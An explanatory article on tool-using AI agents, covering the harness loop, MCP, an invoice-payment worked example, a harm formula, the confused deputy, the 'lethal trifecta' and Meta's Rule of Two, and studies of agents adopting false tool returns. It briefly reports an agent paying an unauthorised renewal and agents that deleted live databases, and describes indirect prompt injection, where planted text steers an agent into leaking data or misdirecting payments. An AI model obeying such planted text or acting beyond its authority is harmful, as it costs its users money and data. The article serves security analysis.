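# How tool use makes AI agents' errors more consequential: false information, hostile text and real actions

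## How a language model acts through tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short fragment (a token) at a time. On its own it can answer a question, draft a letter or explain how to make a bank transfer, but it cannot make the transfer. Over the past few years developers have connected these models to other software, such as search engines, mailboxes, databases, command lines and payment systems. A model with these connections can look things up and also send, buy, change and delete things. The resulting system is usually called an agent, which here means a language model run in a loop where it can call tools and see their results until it finishes a task.

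Agents go wrong for many of the same reasons as chatbots. A source contains a mistake, a record is out of date, somebody has planted a misleading page, or the model makes something up. A person usually reads a chatbot's mistaken answer before deciding what to do, but an agent may already have acted on the mistake. Fairly simple software connects the model to the outside world, and how an error in a web page or database leads to a payment or a deletion depends on that software.

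### One cycle of the loop

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps, which the user carries out one by one. In an agent, ordinary software called the harness takes over the user's part by executing the model's tool calls and feeding back the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model itself "never runs anything on its own".

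Before the user types anything, a developer who wants the model to have a tool writes a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool expects and their types. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the example of `get_stock_price`, with a description that covers what the tool returns (the latest trade price in US dollars), when to use it and what it leaves out. Anthropic's API, through which a developer's program exchanges text with the model, adds these definitions to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next step. If a developer has invented the tool, the model has only the written description to guide it, and Anthropic ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. A dishonest description can therefore mislead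 the model, and a later section covers this form of attack. For a few common tools, such as the command line and the file editor, Anthropic has also trained its models on thousands of successful runs.

Next, the user's request joins the context, and the model generates text. That text is either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a typical call from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tool is `shell`, a command line, and the argument is `cat README.md`, a command that displays a file's contents. The call is a line or two of JSON, a text format for labelled values. When the model finishes writing the call, the command has not yet run.

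The harness then extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's output and runs the corresponding code, which might query a database, fetch a page or send a message. The model takes no part in this step and never receives the tool's code. The harness appends the tool's output, called the tool return, to the context with an identifier that links it to the call, then sends the whole text to the model again. It handles failures the same way. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather service is down, the harness returns the error message with a flag, and the model mentions the problem in its reply.

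The model now continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it writes a message with no tool call. Bolin points out that a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Codex keeps no running session with the model between calls. Instead, the harness sends the full history every time, and each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. At any step, the model can draw only on its training and the text in its prompt.

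### The same loop in symbols

Researchers write this down in a compact form. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, define an agent as a policy that chooses each action on the basis of the context so far. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, add the tools and the outside world explicitly. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, one round of the loop consists of two lines:

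(yₖ, sₖ) = Exec(aₖ, sₖ₋₁)

cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ (rₖ, aₖ, yₖ)

Here cₖ is the context after round k, rₖ the model's reasoning in that round, aₖ its action (a tool call) and yₖ the observation (the tool's return). ⊕ means "append". The starting context c₀ holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The letter s stands for the state of the world outside the conversation, such as an account balance, the files on a disk or the messages in an outbox.

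Executing a tool call thus produces an output yₖ and an external state sₖ, but only yₖ enters the model's context. The model's information about the state therefore comes only from what the tools have reported. When a tool only reads, the state does not change, so sₖ equals sₖ₋₁. A state-changing action is a tool call for which sₖ differs from sₖ₋₁, such as a payment, a message or a deletion.

Appending can't continue indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Bolin explains that once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated list with a shorter one. The model then works from this condensed history, along with any omissions or mistakes introduced in condensing it.

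### From looking things up to acting

The loop took its familiar form in October 2022, when Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few human-written examples that alternated between a thought, an action and an observation. The model then continued the pattern. For factual questions, it could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. A search returned the first five sentences of the article. This is a basic kind of retrieval, which means fetching passages from an outside collection for a model to use as it writes.

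The gains on factual questions were modest and uneven. On Fever, a test in which the model checks claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9 per cent, against 56.3 for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored slightly lower, at 27.4 against 29.4. Yao and colleagues labelled 50 failed HotpotQA runs of each method by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But 23 per cent of ReAct's failures came from searches that turned up nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Retrieval reduced invention but made the model dependent on the quality of what the tool returned.

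Researchers have since disputed why ReAct worked on planning tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning with action. Whatever the source of the gains, any model that uses search still needs software that runs its searches and returns the results.

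Yao and colleagues relied on prompting. A few months later, in *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to use tools. They had a language model propose tool calls at many points in ordinary web text and executed the calls. They kept a call in the training data only if seeing it with its result lowered the model's error in predicting the words that followed by at least a set threshold. The baseline was the smaller of the model's errors with no call and with a call but no result. When the trained model reached the point in a call where the result belonged, the program stopped generation, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. After this training, GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, beat versions of itself without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 points on three sets of statements with a missing fact to fill in. It also beat GPT-3, which is about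 25 times larger.

Toolformer had five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. All five only return information, so a mistaken call could do no worse than spoil a sentence. Schick and colleagues' only technical requirement was that a tool's inputs and outputs be text. That requirement also allows tools that act, since a payment order, for example, can be written as text.

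In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that commercial developers could use, trained to recognise when a request called for a function and to respond with the matching JSON. In one example, the model converts a request to ask a friend out for coffee into a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. In *OpenAI*, a note on the release, the programmer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. At the time of the release, OpenAI advised developers to have users confirm before the software sent an email, published a post or made a purchase.

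Each application still needed its own connector for each source of data. In November 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common standard (MCP). Anyone with data or a service to offer can run an MCP server that exposes it as tools, and any AI application with an MCP client can connect. The first ready-made servers included ones for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the database Postgres. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and at the end of that year Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. The messages have stayed simple. An example request in Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the July 2026 version, calls a tool named `search` with the single argument "otters". The standard changed who supplies the tools. A user can now attach a server that the agent's developer has never seen, and both the tool descriptions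 and the tool returns then come from whoever runs that server.

### Tool use in 2026

Tool use has moved far beyond Toolformer's calculator. Codex, a coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's own machine. Bolin remarks that its main output is often the code it has written or changed, and that its closing message to the user is then little more than a sign that it has finished. Anthropic publishes standard tools for controlling a desktop or a browser, so agents can operate software built for people. MCP servers connect agents to workplace messages and shared files. By Anthropic's account, however, the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that developers have defined themselves to run their own applications' logic. Much of what agents do therefore happens inside company systems that outsiders do not see.

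*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the same shift. Early studies tested whether a model could choose the right tool and format one call correctly. Current work deals with long runs over many tools, in software engineering, office workflows, graphical interfaces and phones. In these runs, some calls write to a system, and later calls depend on the state that earlier calls left.

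It is harder to establish how widely agents act, as opposed to read. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month for the protocol's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year. The figure comes from the company that created the protocol, and many of the downloads may well be repeats by automated systems. It is better evidence of the protocol's spread among developers than of how many payments or deletions agents carry out.

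### A worked example: paying an invoice

Suppose a small firm, Harbour Design, has an agent to help with its accounts. The agent has three tools: `search_email`, `send_payment` and `lookup_supplier`, which reads the firm's supplier database. An employee asks it to pay a bill from a paper supplier. The table lists everything that enters the context, in order, with the origin of each line.

| Line | Round | Origin | Text in the context |
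|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | Developer | Help staff of Harbour Design with accounts. Pay only invoices that the user asks you to pay. (Descriptions of the three tools follow.) |
| 2 | start | User | Please pay Northfield Paper's invoice for September. |
| 3 | 1 | Model, reasoning | The invoice should give the amount. Find the email first. |
| 4 | 1 | Model, tool call | `search_email {"query": "Northfield Paper invoice September"}` |
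| 5 | 1 | Elsewhere: the supplier, through the mail server | Invoice 2041, September deliveries. Amount due: EUR 4,800 by 15 October. Please pay to our usual account. |
| 6 | 2 | Model, reasoning | The amount is EUR 4,800. The account number is still missing. |
| 7 | 2 | Model, tool call | `lookup_supplier {"name": "Northfield Paper"}` |
| 8 | 2 | Elsewhere: the firm's supplier database | `{"name": "Northfield Paper", "account": "NP-4417", "last_updated": "2024-03-11"}` |
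| 9 | 3 | Model, reasoning | Amount and account are both available. Pay the invoice. |
| 10 | 3 | Model, tool call | `send_payment {"payee": "Northfield Paper", "account": "NP-4417", "amount": 4800, "currency": "EUR", "reference": "2041"}` |
| 11 | 3 | Elsewhere: the bank | `{"status": "accepted", "payment_id": "P-7730"}` |
| 12 | end | Model, answer | Northfield Paper's invoice 2041 for EUR 4,800 is paid. |

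Everything goes well here. Two of the three calls only read data, and the other changes the state of the world when the harness executes line 10. The user's one-line request gives the supplier and the month, but not the amount or the account. The model copied the amount from an email written by somebody outside the firm, and the account number from a database entry more than two years old. Its final statement that the invoice is paid is based on line 11, where "accepted" may not mean that the money has arrived.

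### Four kinds of corrupted information

Corrupted information is anything in the context that the agent may act on and that is false, out of date, planted by an attacker or invented by a model. Any of these could have led the agent to send Harbour Design's EUR 4,800 to the wrong account.

The simplest case is a false entry. A clerk may have mistyped the account number when the firm first took on the supplier, so line 8 has been wrong ever since. Or the number may have been correct in March 2024, but Northfield Paper has since changed banks. Line 8 looks the same either way, though its date is a hint that the entry may be old, which the model in the example overlooked. An attacker might also plant the error by emailing "new" bank details in the supplier's name, or by including in the email an instruction addressed to the agent itself.

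The model can also invent information it lacks. If `lookup_supplier` finds no record, the model may make up the account number that the payment tool requires. Anthropic acknowledged in earlier documentation that when a request lacked a required argument, some of its models were likely to ask for it, while others might infer a plausible value. A stricter setting now guarantees that every call matches the tool's schema. This prevents calls with no account number, or with a number where the tool expects text, but it still allows an invented account number in the right format. A tool can also return invented information, because it may use a language model itself. The question-answering tool that Schick and colleagues gave Toolformer was a language model, and its answers entered the text in the same form as the calculator's.

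The four kinds overlap, since a planted email usually contains something false, and a model that summarises a stale record passes on out-of-date information. They differ in where the fault arises and what might expose it, but they all reach the model in the same way. The developer's instructions, the employee's request, the supplier's email, the database entry and the model's own earlier reasoning appear one after another in a single context, and the model computes its next step from all of it. Anthropic bills tool descriptions, calls and returns as tokens like any others. Tools can also return images and documents, which enter the same context.

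The software does attach labels to the text. According to Bolin, OpenAI's API gives each message in the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Anthropic specifies that in its API, a tool return is sent inside a message with the role "user", in a block marked as a tool result. Such labels can influence how the model treats line 5, and training can strengthen that influence. But a label is also part of the input. It does not establish whether the bank details are right, and nothing in the loop itself prevents the model from treating a sentence from the supplier as though the employee had typed it.

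## Why an error costs more when the model can act

Harbour Design's accounts agent can put a wrong account number straight into a payment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that such an action may be difficult to reverse, and that the agent may repeat the mistake before anyone notices. The paper uses this argument to introduce a review of the research and gives no figures for it. The argument combines several claims about probability and harm, which are easier to test separately.

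### Five factors between a false statement and a loss

For one piece of information that reaches an agent, the expected harm is the product of four probabilities and a cost:

expected harm = P(corrupted) × P(adopted) × P(acted on) × P(not stopped) × loss

P(corrupted) is the chance that the information is false, out of date, planted or invented. P(adopted) is the chance that the agent then uses it. Researchers estimate this in experiments with the adoption rate, which is how often the agent's final answer uses corrupted content when a tool returns it. P(acted on) is the chance that the adopted information leads to a state-changing action, and P(not stopped) is the chance that no person, permission check or outside system blocks that action. The loss is the average harm from the actions that get through. Each probability is conditional on the one before it, so the factors can be multiplied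 even when they influence one another.

Tool use raises P(corrupted) mainly by adding sources. A chatbot without tools depends on its training and on what the user types, but an agent may read a mailbox, a database and dozens of web pages in one run. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and that many of these tools can access places where an attacker could leave text.

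It is less clear that an agent adopts false information more readily than a chatbot reading the same page. Both must read data to use it, and the data can sway them without containing any instruction. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and raises a paper's score because the text calls itself the best work in its field. They define the missing property as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), which means that the agent's decision J, given the user's request q and the data d, stays the same when any text δ that is irrelevant to the task is added.

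The largest change is that an agent may act on a claim without a human reading it first. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of processing invoices when a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee recognises that a renewal is a new commitment and refers it to somebody else. Conventional software stops because renewals fall outside its rules. An agent may infer that the renewal will keep invoice processing running, and try to pay for it. Nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract, even though the supplier and the amount may both be permitted.

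An agent's permissions and speed also make a wrong action less likely to be stopped. An agent often works with its user's access rights, so a bank receives a valid transfer request even when the account number is wrong. A single user request can also set off hundreds of tool calls, so the agent may repeat a mistake many times before an employee reads the log.

The harm an error can do depends on what the agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. OpenAI's guide calls the worst such outcome the "maximum completed effect". This effect is small when an agent edits a draft, but it can be large when an agent makes payments or deletes data. A later section covers agents that deleted live databases. Disclosing information can also have a large effect, even if it changes no files, because the recipient can't be made to forget what the agent sent.

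### How small error rates add up over a long run

Suppose that 1 per cent of tool returns are corrupted and that the agent adopts half of them. These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic, not measurements. Each call then has a 0.5 per cent chance of introducing an adopted error, and over n calls the chance of at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

This comes to about 5 per cent for 10 calls, 39 per cent for 100 and 92 per cent for 500.

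The formula assumes that errors are independent, so an error in one call does not change the chance of an error in the next. Real runs rarely fit this assumption. An agent that consults the same database ten times gets ten answers from the same records, which may all be out of date. In the table, the rates stay at 1 per cent and one half, and only the distribution of errors across 100 calls changes. In the two rows with shared sources, each source is either right in every call or wrong in every call, and the agent adopts either everything from a wrong source or nothing.

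| Assumption | Chance of at least one adopted error | Average number of adopted errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 calls independent | 39% | 0.5 |
| Ten sources, ten calls to each | 4.9% | 0.5 |
| One source for all 100 calls | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| All calls independent, and a check catches 80% of adopted errors | 9.5% | 0.1 |

When errors are correlated, their average number stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer runs. If each run relies on a single source, 199 runs in 200 are free of errors and one is wrong from beginning to end. This clustering lowers the risk when one error is enough to cause the damage, as with deleting a database. It is worse for a firm that can absorb an occasional misdirected payment but not a hundred in an afternoon. Errors can also cluster across agents, since every agent that relies on the same wrong page may fail at the same time.

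An error the model has adopted may also cause further errors, because it stays in the context and the model reasons from it at later steps. Syed and colleagues describe an invented fact that leads to an incorrect tool call and then influences later steps. They list this compounding among the features that set agents apart, but do not quantify it. If the effect is strong, the average number of errors per run is higher than the table suggests.

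Checking makes an error less consequential, as the last row shows, if the check relies on something other than the faulty source. Rereading Harbour Design's supplier database would only confirm an old account number, while a telephone call to the supplier would probably reveal that it was out of date.

Not every adopted error does harm, either. If one in ten leads to a state-changing action, and controls stop half of those actions, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 independent calls falls from 39 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. How often errors lead to actions and how often controls stop those actions therefore matter as much as the rate of false information.

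### The invoice with a low and a high payment limit

Suppose Northfield Paper has changed banks and the supplier database still holds the old account. Harbour Design's agent can make payments up to a limit, above which an employee must approve them. As before, a record is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the agent adopts a wrong record half the time. An adopted account number always leads to a payment, because the agent's task is to pay.

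With a limit of EUR 50,000, the agent pays the EUR 4,800 invoice without review. If the money is unrecoverable, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 4,800, or EUR 24 per invoice. With a limit of EUR 500, an employee reviews the payment first. If the employee catches half of the wrong account numbers, the expected loss falls to EUR 12. The limit changes only P(not stopped), because the invoice amount is the same in both cases.

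A forged invoice is different because the attacker chooses the amount. A sensible forger asks for just under the limit, whether that is EUR 500 or EUR 50,000, so each success costs about a hundred times more under the higher limit. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same point about attacks in general in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He equates the impact of a successful attack with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For planted information, then, the loss in the formula is closer to a maximum than to an average. A higher limit probably also attracts more forgeries, which raises P(corrupted).

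Ten forged invoices for EUR 490 each would still pass under the low limit, unless the firm also caps the daily total. The renewal in OpenAI's example would pass too if the subscription were cheap enough. The limit also sends more payments to an employee, who may begin to approve them without checking them.

### The confused deputy

The supplier has no right to move money out of Harbour Design's account, but it can email an agent that has that right. Computer security researchers have long called such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that someone without it can misuse.

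The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

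The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the directory, and it could not specify which it was using. Hardy finds no single line of code at fault. His remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could not have directed anything to the billing file without a token for that file too.

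Harbour Design's agent is in a similar position when it pays into an account that somebody else supplied, because it uses the employee's authority to carry out that person's choice. The email doesn't have to contain an instruction, since false bank details are enough. Hardy's compiler took outside direction through one well-defined input, the file name, but a language model can take direction from any text in its context. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable". He thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only make the problem less likely and less harmful in a language model, and that some uses may be too risky for an organisation to accept.

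David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Under a strict reading, Harbour Design's agent would lose the right to make payments as soon as it opened the supplier's email. That would stop the forger, but it would also keep the agent from doing its job unless an employee approved each payment.

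### Combinations of capabilities

An agent whose only tool searches private files cannot send them to a stranger. Willison calls the combination that makes such a leak possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to find the private data and send it out. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads as if its user had given them.

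The three capabilities can come from separate tools or from one. Willison cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found in those repositories. External communication is hard to prevent, because even a request to load an image can carry stolen text. Harbour Design's agent also has all three capabilities, because it reads private mail, reads messages from strangers, and makes payments with a reference field that the payee can read.

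Willison advises users to avoid the combination, and puts little trust in filters that vendors claim will catch 95 per cent of attacks. His distrust is reasonable because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

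The trifecta covers only data theft. As Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*, it leaves out other harms that an agent with tools can do, such as misdirecting a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills this gap with a broader set of properties: whether an agent can [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's rule allows no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. Meta adapted the idea from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which says browser code should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates that guideline to 2019.

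Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user. The developer can restrict the assistant to mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes B. To limit C, the developer can let it email only trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. Harbour Design's agent has all three properties, so by this rule a person should approve its payments.

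Meta's diagram originally labelled every permitted pair "safe". Willison, in *Prompt injection*, objected that an agent with A and C can still do harm, because untrusted text can trigger changes even when no private data is at stake. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply defends the rule by making it depend on the definition of "sensitive", and Meta's own example shows how hard that definition is to apply. Its research assistant with A and C has no access to the user's accounts, but it fills in forms on arbitrary websites, where a planted instruction could still cause trouble for other people.

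The pair of B and C is a bigger problem here. An agent that reads only trusted sources and can change sensitive systems complies with the rule, but it can still pay into an old account because a trusted database is out of date, or make up a missing argument for a tool call. Meta states that the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. The rule addresses attacks, which are only one source of the corrupted information that an agent may act on.

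### The case that tools reduce harm

Tools also correct false beliefs. In the ReAct experiments, the failures that Yao and colleagues examined included no invented facts once the model had access to Wikipedia. Suppose a model without tools gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. A search tool returns corrupted results 1 per cent of the time, and a sound result corrects half of the model's wrong answers. The tool then corrects 99 answers, but it also returns corrupted results for eight of the 800 questions that the model would have answered correctly. If the model adopts half of those eight results (an override rate of one half), four correct answers become wrong. Errors fall from 200 to 105, so the average loss per error would have to almost double before the tool did more harm than good.

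These illustrative figures support a strong argument, but only for tools that read. A system that only searches and answers gets the full benefit without being able to make payments or delete data. Letting a model act needs a separate justification, and feedback provides part of it. When a coding agent runs a program that fails, the failure shows up within seconds. Willison recommends giving such agents automated tests and detailed error messages. This is a practitioner's advice rather than a measured result, and it suits work where mistakes show quickly. Feedback is less useful for payments, because a bank can return "accepted" even when the money goes to the wrong account.

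Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that agents need less human intervention than they did. Between August and December 2025, the success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled on its staff's hardest tasks, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. These findings don't separate the effect of feedback from that of better models, or include errors that nobody caught.

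An agent's expected harm should be compared with that of the people or software that would otherwise do the same work. In OpenAI's comparison, an employee notices the unusual renewal, but real employees miss things, and in one version of the Harbour Design example a clerk had mistyped the account number. OpenAI gives no error rates for agents, people or software, so its comparison explains how their failures differ but not which fails least. An agent could make fewer mistakes per payment than a clerk and still cause a larger loss if it repeated the same mistake across many payments before anyone looked.

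### Which factors researchers have measured

There is no general estimate of P(corrupted). Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 skills, which are add-on packages for agents, in which 26.1 per cent had at least one security vulnerability. The audit did not measure how often tools return false information. A sponsored article on SC Media, a security news site, reports a Google study that found 32 per cent more malicious attempts at prompt injection on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. That increase does not show how many pages an agent would have to read before it met one. The next section covers controlled tests, which provide better evidence on adoption.

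For the later factors, the most direct data come from Anthropic's study, which had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls on the company's public API. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on highly complex ones. These figures show that safeguards exist, but they don't measure how often those safeguards stop a wrong action, which is needed to estimate P(not stopped). They also cover only one provider, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

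Users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work well for file edits, which the user can reverse, but an interruption after a payment comes too late. At the time of the study, Claude Code required manual approval for each action by default. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has since made auto mode, which spares users most of these approvals, the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

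Only 0.8 per cent of the calls in Anthropic's sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. This is the best available figure against the more alarming claims about agents' errors, but nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm each irreversible action might do. To address this, Syed and colleagues offer four tiers of deployment, from information retrieval that a person can easily verify to irreversible harm in healthcare and critical infrastructure. They describe their severity ratings for individual failures as their own illustrative judgements.

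## When a tool returns something false

Researchers estimate how readily agents adopt corrupted information by altering what a tool returns and then checking the agent's answer. In the experiments below, the altered text is false, like the old account number in Harbour Design's supplier database, but it contains no instructions. The next section covers text that tries to direct the agent.

### Conflicts between memory and context

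A language model can answer from what it learnt in training, called its parametric knowledge, or from the text in its context. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict, and they first studied such conflicts by placing a wrong passage directly in the prompt. ClashEval, a 2024 test by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, measured how much models rely on a wrong passage when their own first answer was correct. According to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), ClashEval related this reliance to the size of the error and the model's confidence in its first answer. It also tested corrections based on the model's probabilities.

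In that kind of test, the model can't choose what it reads. An agent writes its own queries, decides how often to call a tool and can look for a second source, so it has more chances to catch an error. Yang and colleagues examined how often agents accept the error anyway.

### How the overreliance study worked

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and altered only the part of each return that mattered for the answer.

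For web search, Yang and colleagues used 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a collection that sorts questions by how quickly their answers change. The agent sent its own queries to a search service, and another model then rewrote the results to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. They also tried unrelated answers, such as "11", and invented ones, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

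The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate language model that an agent can delegate work to. The task was to summarise documents from a set of 45: 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels, and 15 papers published after every model's training data ended. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each document, without the source text. In the corrupted version, one main claim was false. For example, the corrupted summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, described this design as using convolution instead of attention.

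The third tool, a code executor, ran the agent's Python code for 300 calculations. The researchers' software multiplied every number in the output by a factor fixed for each problem. In the plausible condition, this at most doubled or halved the size of the result, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

The study calculates the adoption rate only over cases where the false content reached the agent. Its second measure, the override rate, is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives the averages over the 14 models for plausible errors.

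| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models, for instance, could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

Agents adopted less plausible errors less often, but still adopted some. They adopted unrelated search answers in 12.6 per cent of cases and invented ones in 36.9 per cent. When the executor's result was wrong by more than a factor of two, they adopted it in 24.5 per cent of cases. The 35.5 per cent in the table combines false numbers with the right sign, which agents adopted 56.3 per cent of the time, and false numbers with the sign reversed, which they adopted 14.7 per cent of the time.

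No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, adopted 4.9 per cent of plausible errors from the code executor but 67.7 per cent of those from search. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4 per cent of those from the code executor and 83.4 per cent of those from search, although it solved 93.6 per cent of the calculations on its own.

Larger models did somewhat better on search. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the questions and found adoption rates between 48.9 and 59.3 per cent and override rates between 33.3 and 40.0 per cent. These figures are rough because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6 to 54.5 per cent.

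### Longer tasks and combined tools

On questions that require several searches, three models had an average override rate of 47.3 per cent. On arithmetic problems in everyday language, seven models averaged 21.4 per cent. The highest rate, 91.9 per cent, came from multiple-choice questions about long documents, which the agent could learn about only from a sub-agent's report. That rate is weaker evidence of overreliance than it looks, because some of the models' "correct" answers were probably lucky guesses. Without the report, the models answered 40.3 per cent of the four-option questions correctly on average, and it is sensible to abandon a guess when a report gives a different answer.

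Yang and colleagues also built 54 problems that needed two tools. The agent had to find a literary fact, look up the matching value in a table, and use that value in a calculation. When both tools returned correct results, six models averaged 98.8 per cent accuracy with a sub-agent and the code executor, and 98.4 per cent with search and the code executor. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 26.2 and 19.8 per cent respectively.

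These results are close to what one would expect if agents adopted each error independently. In the search version, agents adopted 62.6 per cent of the false facts and 52.7 per cent of the false calculations. If the two were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be (1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527), or about 18 per cent. The comparison is approximate because some runs did not receive both corrupted returns, but it suggests that receiving one false return did little to protect agents from the other.

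The design of the search experiment probably made agents adopt false answers more often. Every corrupted search output had to contain the same false answer, and the editing removed the true one, so an agent that searched again found more support for the error. On the real web, a second search might well turn up a correct page.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much false search results affect older models' answers. It scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. On questions that combine several Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with sound search results and 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence. Its score fell to 9.5 when every search returned a related but wrong page, but only to 39.1 when the first search was misleading and later ones were sound, so most of the drop came from misleading results that continued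 across searches.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

With six of the models, Yang and colleagues also compared false content returned by a tool with the same kind of content in the user's message. The source made little difference for search and sub-agent summaries, but a large difference for calculations. Agents adopted 40.2 per cent of the false numbers from the code executor and 1.8 per cent of those from the user. On problems the agents could solve themselves, the rates were 39.4 and 0.2 per cent.

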